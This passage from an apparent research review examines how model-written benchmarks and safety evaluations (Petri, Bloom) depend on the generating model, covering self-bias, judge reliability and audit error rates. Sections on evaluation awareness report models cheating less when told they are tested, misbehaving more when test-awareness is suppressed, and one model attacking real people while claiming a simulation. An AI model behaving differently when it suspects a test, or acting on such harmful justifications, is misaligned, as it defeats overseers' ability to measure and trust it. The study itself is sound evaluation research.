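An average near zero can also hide large differences between models. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on tasks that require online tools such as databases and file stores. On average, models scored 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own model family. But GLM-5.1 completed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. Removing each model's own-family tasks moved GLM-5.1 from second to third place and hardly changed the rest of the ranking.

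The tasks written by GLM-5.1's own family may have been easier for all models. The scoring could also favour the family that wrote a task. Each task comes from an earlier successful run, and the test replays the tool responses recorded in that run. If a model makes a call that isn't in the recording, it receives an error. A model related to the one that produced the run may be more likely to make the same calls.

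Zheng and colleagues measure family bias by subtracting a model's accuracy on other families' tests from its accuracy on its own family's tests, so a family that writes easy tests would appear to favour itself. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) instead adjusts for the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Using 560 questions from each of three generators, it found no significant advantage for any family.

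How questions are selected can even put a model at a disadvantage. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar test, kept questions that members of a five-model panel got wrong. This lowered the scores of some panel members and other models from the same families. On questions chosen without reference to their own family, Meta's models scored 0.12 higher and those of DeepSeek and xAI scored 0.07 higher, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

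### Which of these biases can affect counterfactual tests?

Counterfactual tests avoid wrong labels, the largest source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' study, because the label is whatever the target model answers.

Subject matter and style can still affect the results when the target model writes its own questions, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in Chen and colleagues' study. A model might choose topics on which its answers are consistent with its explanations, which would raise its precision. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the effects of subject matter and style added up to 0.045 for mathematics and 0.014 for language understanding. Those figures are based on whether models answered correctly, so they are only a loose guide to how predictable a model's answers would be.

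A predictor closely related to the target model may share its mistakes, which can make explanations look less useful. In the Casablanca example, a predictor from the same family as GPT-4 might also treat pork belly as easy to find there, and so predict GPT-4's answer without the explanation. Its accuracy without explanations would rise, leaving less room for improvement. On an ordinary benchmark, by contrast, shared mistakes raise a model's score.

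A judge can introduce grading bias when it decides which questions to keep or whether an open-ended output matches a prediction. Filters that depend on the target model's answers can also affect that model's score, as in M-GATE. Hase and Potts used such a filter to select cases where the target model disagreed with the predictor.

The only direct sign of self-bias in a counterfactual test so far is a weak pattern in Hong and Roth's results, where GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each did best relative to the other on the questions it wrote. If the pattern is real, wrong labels can't have caused it, so the most likely causes are the subjects and style of the questions.

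## Do safety tests written by models depend on their generators too?

Safety researchers also have language models write tests of behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or self-preservation (resisting shutdown or replacement). These tests, which usually have no correct answers, measure how often a target model shows the behaviour, and that rate depends on the situations the generator invents. Experiments show that changing the generator can shift both the situations and the measured rate. The reports on the two main tools include no test of whether changing the generator also changes which target models look safest.

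### The first model-written safety tests

Perez and colleagues (2022) built 154 datasets at Anthropic for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. For most of them, one model wrote statements that someone with a given trait would or would not agree with. A second model estimated how well each statement fitted its "agree" or "disagree" label, and the researchers kept the statements with the most confident estimates. They then asked the model being tested whether it would make each statement.

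Crowd workers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels. In these tests, larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back. More training on human feedback also made models express a stronger wish to avoid shutdown.

The ratings show that the items were on topic, but not that they fairly sampled the situations in which a trait might appear. Keeping only items with confident labels favours clear-cut statements, much as asking for answers the generator can "confidently guess" favours predictable questions.

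Sixteen of the datasets cover risks from advanced AI, such as power-seeking, and have both human-written and model-written questions on each topic. Researchers compared the two kinds in 2024. On average, GPT-3.5's rate of choosing the worrying answer differed between them by 14 percentage points, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. In the most extreme case, Haiku appeared to seek power on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

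That extreme case may come from an error in the answer key. The same researchers found that the keys for the power-seeking and wealth-seeking questions were inverted. If the 88% also comes from an inverted key, the true rate is 12%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13 and reverses.

The average gap fell to 2 or 3 points when a newer model rewrote the questions, but only after the researchers added topics from the human-written set to the prompt. The choice of topics therefore probably explains part of the original gap, although correct answer keys could also have helped reduce it.

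Some of the original model-written items also gave away their purpose. One answer choice ended with a hint that it showed the system seeking power. Other items had no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. But the human-written questions were not a reliable standard either. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, rated their quality 7.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones.

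### How Petri and Bloom produce a test

Newer tools generate whole conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. Anthropic launched one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers give Petri a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. A model called the auditor then simulates that situation for the target, the model being tested. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the target's system message (its standing instructions), send the target messages, invent tools and make up their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach.

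*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Anthropic tool, which measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Researchers describe the behaviour and can add example conversations. A model first expands their description into a fuller account of what to look for, which later stages use.

| Task | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to test | Researchers write seed instructions | Researchers describe a behaviour |
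| Invent the details of each scenario | Auditor | Ideation model |
| Play the user and simulate the tools | Auditor | Rollout model |
| Score the conversation | Judge | Judge, with a second judge to summarize the results |

One model can do all of these jobs in Bloom, or researchers can assign a different model to each. The judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the main result is:

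**elicitation rate** = conversations with a score of 7 or more ÷ all conversations

Gupta and colleagues measured this rate for 16 models on four behaviours, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, ran them and judged the results. Several of the target models were also Claude models, so the kind of self-bias found in ordinary benchmarks could affect the comparison. The experiment had no second generator to check for this.

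Target models also don't all get the same test. By default, Bloom can generate new scenarios on each run, and the rollout model adapts to the target's replies. Differences between targets' results can therefore partly reflect differences between their conversations. Researchers can avoid this in Bloom by using fixed single-message tests.

### Replacing the model that writes or runs the scenarios

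To see how the choice of generator affects a test of political bias, Gupta and colleagues had four models write 100 questions each. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions asking for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the others, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and nearly all of GPT-5's questions were neutral.

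Adding two politically charged examples to the generation prompt, one from each side, also made the questions more charged in both directions. When the generator could search the web and the prompt suggested looking at the two parties' websites, it wrote mostly neutral policy questions. The report is inconsistent about the effect of the generator's reasoning effort. The main text describes the effect as not meaningful, but the appendix describes an almost perfect balance across the political spectrum when reasoning was switched off.

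The team measured only the questions and did not test a target model on the four sets, so the effect on its bias scores is unknown. The effect could be large, since a model that discusses policy neutrally might still agree with a user who asks a heated question.

A second experiment did measure the effect on scores. Opus 4.1 wrote 50 scenarios for each of three unusual behaviours, and four rollout models ran them. The targets were an ordinary Claude model and a copy instructed to show the behaviour. Opus 4.1 judged every conversation, so only the rollout model changed.

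One of the behaviours was growing more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. With GPT-5 as the rollout model, the instructed copy scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about 6 points with the other rollout models. A researcher who used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the behaviour was almost absent.

To Gupta and colleagues, Opus 4.1 seemed better at drawing out behaviour in conversation and GPT-5 at simulating technical environments. Opus 4.1 also separated the two versions of the target best overall, but it wrote the scenarios, ran them and judged the results itself, and the experiment can't show how much that helped.

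Bloom detects behaviours that researchers have deliberately added to a model. For nine of ten such behaviours, it gave clearly higher scores to a copy of the model instructed to show the behaviour than to the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the copy. But this was a fairly easy test, because the copy's instructions used the same description of the behaviour that Bloom received.

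### Does the order of the target models change?

The closest evidence on rankings comes from Bloom's test of self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to choose an option connected with itself when it should judge neutrally. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models under several versions of the test. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when they show no overall agreement.

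They describe the rankings as mostly robust to the number of example conversations and the length of the test. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every version, and W is high even if only one of the four models keeps the same rank. If Sonnet 4.5 always ranked last for bias and the other three models fell in random order, W would average about 0.7.

| What varied | Versions | Kendall's W | Expected W if only last place is stable |
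|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example conversations | 5 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Maximum length of the conversation | 4 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning effort of the model running the test | 4 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

The last column is calculated from the number of models and versions. The results support Sonnet 4.5 being the least biased of the four models, but don't show that the order of Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 was stable.

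Reasoning effort had the largest effect, with a W of 0.38. If one of four models were always ranked least biased on its own, W would be at least 0.6. Sonnet 4.5 must therefore have shared or lost that position at least once, although the report describes it as the least biased throughout. The same model ran the test each time, and only the amount of reasoning changed. Using a different model could change the order even more, but the report doesn't test this.

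Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each auditor tested each target model on 181 seed instructions, and each judge scored all 362 conversations per target.

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Opus 4.5 was also one of the judges, and both models had a closely related model among the auditors. They may have behaved best because both are newer than many of the other targets. The reported averages combine both auditors and all three judges, so we can't tell from them whether either model did better with an auditor or judge from its own family.

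Anthropic also warns that the size of a Petri score means little by itself, because it depends on how many seed instructions could plausibly bring out the behaviour. If 20 of 100 seeds give a model an opportunity to deceive and it deceives in half of those, its deception rate is 10%. Adding 100 seeds with no such opportunity would halve that rate without any change in the model. Comparisons between models are more meaningful, as long as every model gets the same seeds.

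### How closely the judge agrees with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 Bloom conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which they acknowledge probably helped both models.

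The 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, or about three each, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge recognizes any particular behaviour. People and Opus 4.1 agreed most consistently on very low and very high scores. Disagreements about mid-range scores can still affect the elicitation rate, because only scores of 7 or higher count towards it.

The judges also differed in how repeatable their scores were. When they scored the same conversation five times, the Claude models rarely changed their scores, but GPT-5's varied considerably, especially on self-preservation. A consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake, and *Petri 2.0* reports no comparison between its three judges' scores and human scores.

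### How often target models suspect a test

A model-written conversation can contain details that would be odd in real use, such as an implausible user, contradictory tool results or an obvious temptation to misbehave. The target model may then identify the conversation as a likely test and behave differently. Anthropic distinguishes these avoidable clues from clues that the task requires. For example, a test of whether a model misuses unusual authority has to give it that authority.

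Researchers can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, either in what it writes or in its internal activity, and the two methods give different kinds of figures. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

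*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, taken from the model's system card, the developer's report on a new model. This is the share of automated audits in which internal readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. For three earlier Claude models, the share was 32 to 36%. The 43% doesn't conflict with the 96% because its definition is stricter. cheema objects that the system card omits the direction and size of the effect on behaviour.

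Neither figure measures how much of the suspicion comes from having a model write the scenarios. To find out, researchers would have to give target models comparable scenarios written by people and by several generators, and none of these reports does that.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

In Bloom's test of self-preferential bias, Sonnet 4.5 showed less bias in conversations where it seemed aware of the test. Removing these and other flawed conversations raised the elicitation rate slightly. But the link between awareness and lower bias is only a correlation, and a clumsy scenario could both reveal that it is a test and fail to bring out the bias.

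Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence. In one, described in a Claude system card quoted in Ivanov's forum thread, Anthropic suppressed an internal pattern associated with being tested. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more in automated audits. Suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model does not fully explain the change.

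Telling a model about the test can also change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that gave models a chance to cheat and added one line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

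Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that what a model thinks a test is measuring can affect its decisions more than whether it knows it is being tested. They studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect on how often it made the right decision. Naming the evaluation's correct objective raised that rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it.

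This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line hinted at the objective by mentioning behaviour. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a possibility.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that misunderstands an artificial scenario can look less safe than it is, so suspicion is not always a reason to think that a model is less safe than its test results suggest.

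A model may also behave worse because it believes its situation isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this.

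But Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Do more realistic scenarios help?

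Anthropic tested two ways of making Petri's scenarios more realistic. Researchers rewrote the seed instructions to add specific names and places, remove phrases that implied a lack of oversight, and make opportunities to misbehave less obvious. They also added a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and has the auditor rewrite any that seem implausible.

| Change | Median fall in voiced suspicion, Claude models |
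|---|---|
| Rewritten seeds | 21.7% |
| Realism checker | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These reductions are relative, so a model that voiced suspicion in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21% with both changes. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too, but has no firm evidence of how much.

Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most target models, but several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic read the conversations and found that this was probably because the opportunities for such actions now came later and among ordinary material, so some models missed or ignored them. A researcher who saw only the scores might have concluded that these models had become safer.

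Models may be less likely to suspect a test when the scenario is based on real use. OpenAI starts its simulations from the opening parts of real conversations, and reports that this context seems to reduce awareness of testing significantly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulations of work inside an AI company. None of the tested models could reliably distinguish records of these simulations from records of real deployments. The study dates from April 2026, before Mythos 5.2, and newer models may be better at this.

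## How are generated questions and labels checked, and what do the checks miss?

Besides checking realism, researchers compute statistics on the questions, apply the score to deliberately bad explanations, compare predictors with people, have models filter the items, read the items themselves, and compare the resulting rankings with those from human-written tests. Each check can expose some faults, but most cover one item at a time. A generator influences a test largely through which items it writes, so the test can be skewed even if each question is sound.

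### Flip rates and edit distances

The cheapest checks need no human readers. Hong and Roth computed two, the label flip rate and edit distance, for their seven question sets. Edit distance is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn the original question into the new one, divided by the original's length. It can exceed 1 if the new question is much longer.

| Questions | Flip rate | Edit distance | Gain in points |
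|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 0.78 | 20.5 |
| By GPT-4 | 52.5% | 0.71 | 14.9 |
| By Llama-3.3 | 51.7% | 0.63 | 18.0 |
| Presupposition flip | 53.4% | 1.48 | 18.6 |
| Added context | 34.9% | 1.26 | 1.0 |
| Lexical substitution | 40.1% | 0.20 | 15.1 |
| Scalar adjustment | 39.7% | 0.18 | 23.4 |

The last column repeats the gains from GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations with GPT-4.1 as the predictor.

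The flip rate can show whether a predictor would do well by always repeating or always reversing the model's original answer. With added context, the model kept its answer about 65% of the time, so always repeating it would be right that often. Neither strategy helps when the flip rate is near 50%. The three sets that language models wrote freely all pass this check, with flip rates within 3 points of one another. But the flip rate does not measure difficulty, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on these sets before it saw any explanation ranged from 49% to 66%. Lexical substitution and scalar adjustment match on both flip rate and accuracy before explanations, but their gains still differ by 8 points.

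A counterfactual's distance from the original matters when researchers can measure it properly. Mayne and colleagues built sets of real records that differed from the original in at most one, three or five features, and the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B fell as the limit rose. Counting changed words is a cruder measure, because replacing "all" with "some" can reverse the answer, while adding a sentence of background may not change it.

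These measures come from research on edited texts. The survey by Wang, Qiu and colleagues lists four standard criteria for such edits: the edit produces the desired label, stays small, reads naturally and differs from other edits of the same text. None of these criteria involves an explanation, so a question can meet all four and still be unrelated to the explanation it is supposed to test. Variety doesn't predict precision either. Chen and colleagues found that the correlation between an explanation's generality and its precision was never above 0.05.

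### Deliberately bad explanations

A negative control is a case in which a sound measure should give a bad score. Chen and colleagues used one when they made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so it was always arguing for a wrong answer. On yes/no questions, a score well below 50% means that the explanations led predictors to guess wrong more often than right. Precision clearly drops when explanations fail this badly.

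The control produced a gap of 45 points, but the differences researchers want to measure are much smaller. GPT-4's explanations beat GPT-3.5's by 5.5 points on the same dataset, and chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations differed by less than 3. A measure could pass the control easily and still rank two reasonable explanations in the wrong order. A more demanding control would weaken explanations gradually, for instance by falsifying one claim in a known share of them, and test whether precision falls as the explanations get worse.

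Mayne and colleagues ran a different check on the Qwen 3 models, using a baseline in which predictors saw only the new question. Accuracy still rose for every model when predictors also received the target model's original answer and explanation, which supports the main finding. But the ranking of the models changed. Qwen3-0.6B, which had the lowest normalized gain in the main experiment, now had the highest. It gave nearly the same answer to every question, so predictors did badly without seeing any of its answers but improved greatly after seeing one.

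### Agreement with people

Researchers who replace human predictors with a model usually check that the two agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guess at random will agree about half the time on yes/no questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa** = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people each answer "yes" half the time and agree on 75 of 100 questions, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.5. Chen and colleagues report these values:

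| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing the better reply | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

On the second task, GPT-4 agreed with the workers slightly more than the workers agreed with one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgements were less noisy than the workers'.

That may be right, but agreement with noisy annotators is weak evidence for it. Suppose two people each answer 75% of yes/no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree 62.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.25. A model with the same accuracy and its own independent mistakes has the same kappa with each of them, so matching their agreement only shows that the model is as unreliable as they are. A perfect model would have a kappa of 0.5 with each person. A model that copied one of the two people would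 average 0.63, which is higher than the perfect model's score.

Some of the noise in the labels comes from ambiguity in the task. Annotators had to answer at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualifying exam, so carelessness can't explain all of it. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, and the follow-up question was whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation implied an answer because it showed how to settle such questions, while others thought it didn't because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. A model's agreement with the majority here shows only that its output fits the majority's convention for what an explanation implies.

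Hong and Roth report that their model predictor gave the same answer as their volunteers on 60% of questions without explanations and 59% with them. Their breakdown by question type shows that these figures are for GPT-3.5-turbo. The stronger predictor, GPT-4.1, matched the volunteers on an average of 57% of questions with or without explanations, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

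The averages also hide large differences between question types. With explanations, GPT-3.5-turbo matched people on 82% of the questions with added context and 30% of the presupposition flips. For GPT-4.1, explanations raised agreement on the presupposition flips from 34% to 60% and lowered it on added context from 66% to 48%. Each figure seems to rest on about 50 questions, so the margins of error are wide, but a single overall figure can't justify replacing people with models on every type of question. Researchers also can't rely on people's ratings of how convincing an explanation is, because in Chen and colleagues' study those ratings were almost unrelated to precision.

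### Judges that accept wrong labels

Models also serve as filters. In ordinary benchmarks they check the answer key, and in counterfactual tests they usually determine which questions can be answered from the explanation.

Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detect wrong labels. They showed the models texts that people had edited to change the label, each with either the right label or a wrong one. The models rated how well the label fitted from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 counted as acceptance. The two tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and logical inference, where the label records whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither.

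| Task | GPT-3.5 accepts right label | GPT-3.5 accepts wrong label | GPT-4 accepts right label | GPT-4 accepts wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96% | 23% | 92% | 1% |
| Inference, first sentence edited | 99% | 94% | 88% | 41% |
| Inference, second sentence edited | 99% | 96% | 96% | 42% |

If 100 of 1,000 inference items had wrong labels, GPT-3.5 would remove only 5 of the mislabeled items at these average rates, so filtering with it would change almost nothing. GPT-4 would remove 59 of them along with 76 correctly labeled items, leaving 41 wrong labels among 865 items, or about 5%.

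The supplied label seems to influence the judges. GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every wrong label it was shown, but when Nguyen and colleagues hid the label and asked for a classification, it chose the right one 55% to 63% of the time. Hiding the label therefore makes a judge's verdict more independent. However, GPT-4 chose the right label for only 59% to 76% of the items, so a filter that required a match would discard many good items.

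Some bad items technically meet the request. When asked to make one sentence imply another, a generator sometimes copied the other sentence. Identical sentences do imply each other, and GPT-4 gave perfect scores to the copies it judged. Copying was rare, at most about 4% of any generator's items. GPT-4 also tended to score its own edits highly. The researchers read 14 film reviews for which GPT-4 had rated its own edit above an expert's on all three criteria, and they disagreed with it on 12. They suspect that GPT-4 rated its own versions higher because it had removed violent or sexual content, although removing such content was not one of the criteria.

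GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, but a later study of 15 judges also found large errors. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the judges with 90 people on whether edits by five generators had changed the correct label. The judges that most often came close to people's judgments came from a different model family than the generator and had not been trained on the dataset. Judges trained on the dataset were generally the most accurate on the original task but often matched people poorly on the edits, so benchmark scores were a poor basis for choosing a judge.

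Even the best judge's flip rate differed from people's by an average of 22.78 points. The published differences imply that judges mostly found fewer flips than people did on news topics and logical inference, and more on film reviews, so no single correction would fix the judges' rates. The human flip rates are also uncertain. People agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55), and they labelled just 45 edits for each combination of generator, method and dataset, a sample small enough to allow errors of up to about 15 points by itself.

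Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. *Beyond Consensus* examined 14 models that checked the validity of other models' outputs.

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), all 14 judges missed the same 26% of invalid labels, and they unanimously caught only 2%. Discarding every item that at least one judge rejects would remove 74% of the invalid labels, but it would also remove 42% of the valid ones, since the judges unanimously accepted only 58% of those.

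### Edits that produce impossible cases

Reading the questions can reveal faults that none of these measures would reliably find. The clearest examples come from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), which uses generated edits to find out what really influences a model's answers.

In one paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 still preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time.

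To do this at scale, an auxiliary model lists the concepts in a question, proposes other values for each, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. It also records which concepts the target model's explanations present as influential. The score compares the two:

**faithfulness** = correlation, across concepts, between how much changing a concept shifts the answers and how often explanations cite it

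The method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others. That works for the age and gender of job applicants, but many facts about a person depend on one another. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to their own datasets, they found contradictory cases:

- An edit moved a breast cancer patient from her sixties to her thirties, but the description still placed her menopause at or after age 40.
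- An edit promoted an employee from an entry-level post to an executive one and left his salary below $3,000 a month.
- An edit to a self-driving-car dilemma exchanged the passengers and the pedestrians but not their fates, so that a crash into a barrier killed people on the crossing and spared those in the car.

All three edits are fluent, and the first two are small. The target model will still answer each edited question, so each gets a label, and the answer may well differ from the original one. The score then depends partly on how the model responds to a contradiction, which its explanation of the original case did not need to cover.

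The three faults are not equally serious, though. The patient can't exist and the crash makes no sense, but the badly paid executive is just unusual. Mayne and colleagues object that no such person occurs in the data, but a researcher needs such a record to test whether rank matters independently of salary. Isolating a single cause therefore requires some unrealistic cases. The examples also don't show how often such faults occur, only that they do.

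For their test on social stereotypes, Mayne and colleagues kept the method's steps but used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, to check that each edited case was possible. This should remove the worst cases, but it relies on another model to judge what is possible.

### How many generated items are bad?

Several audits have estimated the share of faulty items in benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues applied automatic checks and a model judge to their 16,669 generated items, which removed 10.7%. The share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen3 model. Two people then rated a sample and found fatal flaws in 5 of 146 items, or 3.4%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. The raters' agreement was also low (an alpha of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

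For *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well models know their own limits, one author checked 420 model-written and model-verified items without seeing the automatic labels. The author disagreed with the labels on 42 items (10%). Of these disagreements, 35 came from a single experiment, and all 35 occurred because software misread the output. The other experiments had 7 disagreements in 200 items (3.5%).

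An audit's result also depends on what the auditors are asked to check. Annotators passed 149 of 150 items in *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context. They were members of the research group, could not consult outside materials, and were told to assume that the source facts were correct. The result shows that the items follow the intended design, but a false fact in the source would have passed.

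*Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether models can recognize research designs with a planted flaw. Validators saw the original design, the altered one and the intended flaw, then decided whether the flaw was real and made the design worse. Of the 88 items that at least two of three top models had answered correctly, the validators judged 82 valid. The rate was much lower for items that the top models had failed.

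Human-written benchmarks are an imperfect standard of comparison because they have errors too. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that about 30 of the first 100 items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid in one widely used version. Nearly all of these were grading problems, while about one question was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer key.

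| Audit | Items checked | Faulty or disputed | What limits the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 146 | 3.4% | Low agreement between raters |
| *MIRROR* | 420 | 10% (3.5% outside one experiment) | One auditor, who was also an author |
| *MisleadQA* | 150 | 0.7% | Took the source facts as correct |
| *Tampered ML* | 88 easier items | 7% | Harder items were worse |
| *Fantastic Bugs*, human-written items | 100 | About 30% | Mostly grading problems |

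These percentages measure different things, so they are a poor basis for ranking the benchmarks. The *Tampered ML* result has the widest consequences. The strongest models all get the easy items right, so comparisons between them depend on the hard items, where bad labels are most common. An average error rate over the whole benchmark therefore understates how much bad labels affect those comparisons. The validators also saw the intended flaw before judging it, and people may be as inclined as models to agree with an answer they have been shown.

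Because random samples contain few bad items, some researchers use models' answers to decide which items to check. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each model from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If strong models fail an item that weaker ones pass, a wrong label is a likely cause. Of the items that Land's method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Some errors had passed unchanged from older datasets into benchmarks built on them. The method would miss a wrong label if strong models gave the same wrong answer, because that answer would be marked correct.

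*Fantastic Bugs* instead used a model, OpenAI's o1, for the first review. The model received each question with its official answer and several models' responses, and 98% of the items it flagged as invalid were in fact invalid. That figure doesn't measure how many invalid items o1 missed.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that invalid items also make it harder to tell models apart with a benchmark. Across their six generators, the share of removed items correlated at −0.62 with discrimination, which measures how closely success on an item goes with success on the rest of the test. But six data points are very few, and GPT-5 mini accounts for most of the pattern. Without it, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only −0.15.

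### Agreement with an established ranking

Researchers also check whether a generated benchmark ranks models in the same order as a human-written one. The correlations reported for Silencer reach 0.94 in mathematics. A very low correlation would suggest that the generated benchmark measures something else.

High agreement between the model rankings from a new test and an old one is harder to interpret than low agreement. If leaked questions have raised some models in the old ranking, a new test that avoids the leak should rank them differently. The two tests may also share content. Zheng and colleagues' generators worked from summaries of the topics and terms in existing benchmarks, so some of the agreement with those benchmarks comes from the shared material.

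Zheng and colleagues use a consensus ranking based on the generated tests as an alternative reference. This is more plainly circular, because if most generators share a bias, the consensus will contain it too, and a test without the bias would look faulty.

Rank correlations also give little weight to the comparisons people care about most. If two tests rank ten models identically except that the top three are reversed, the correlation is still 0.95. Rank correlations can miss wrong labels too, because errors that lower every model's score by a similar amount leave the order unchanged.

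Counterfactual tests of explanations usually have no human-written questions for comparison, because the questions depend on what each explanation claims. Having people write questions for a sample of explanations need not be expensive. Wang, Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that editing and verifying one text takes four to five minutes and costs about $0.80. At that rate, 500 questions would cost about $400, although questions that test a specific explanation would probably take longer to write.

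## Which study designs make results depend less on the generator?

Checks can remove faulty questions, but the generator still wrote the ones that remain. Researchers can design a study to limit this influence by running the target model many times to measure each label, taking the counterfactuals from existing data, or using several generators, prompts and predictors and reporting how much the results vary. Someone or something still has to choose what the test covers in all three designs. That choice matters, because studies using the first two designs disagree about whether models' ordinary explanations help a predictor.

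### Measuring labels with repeated runs

Karvonen and colleagues call their pipeline CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. Models look for surprising behaviour and suggest reasons for it, but the labels come from running the target model again on edited prompts. The evaluation version has four steps:

1. Sample: the target model responds 30 times to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
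2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6, the investigator, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question for recognizing the behaviour in a single response.
3. Investigate: Opus edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit the target model responds 30 more times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes/no question for every response.
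4. Verify: Opus reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the proposed explanation. The researchers keep cases that average at least 8 out of 10 over five reviews.

Another model, Opus 4.8, then picks up to four experiments per case, two that reveal the cause and two that rule out a plausible alternative. Each experiment becomes a claim that the edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points, and a predictor judges whether the claim is true. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The pipeline discards claims with changes in between.

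The random-number function whose range Gemma-3-27B misstated shows how the thresholds work. The original error rate was 87%.

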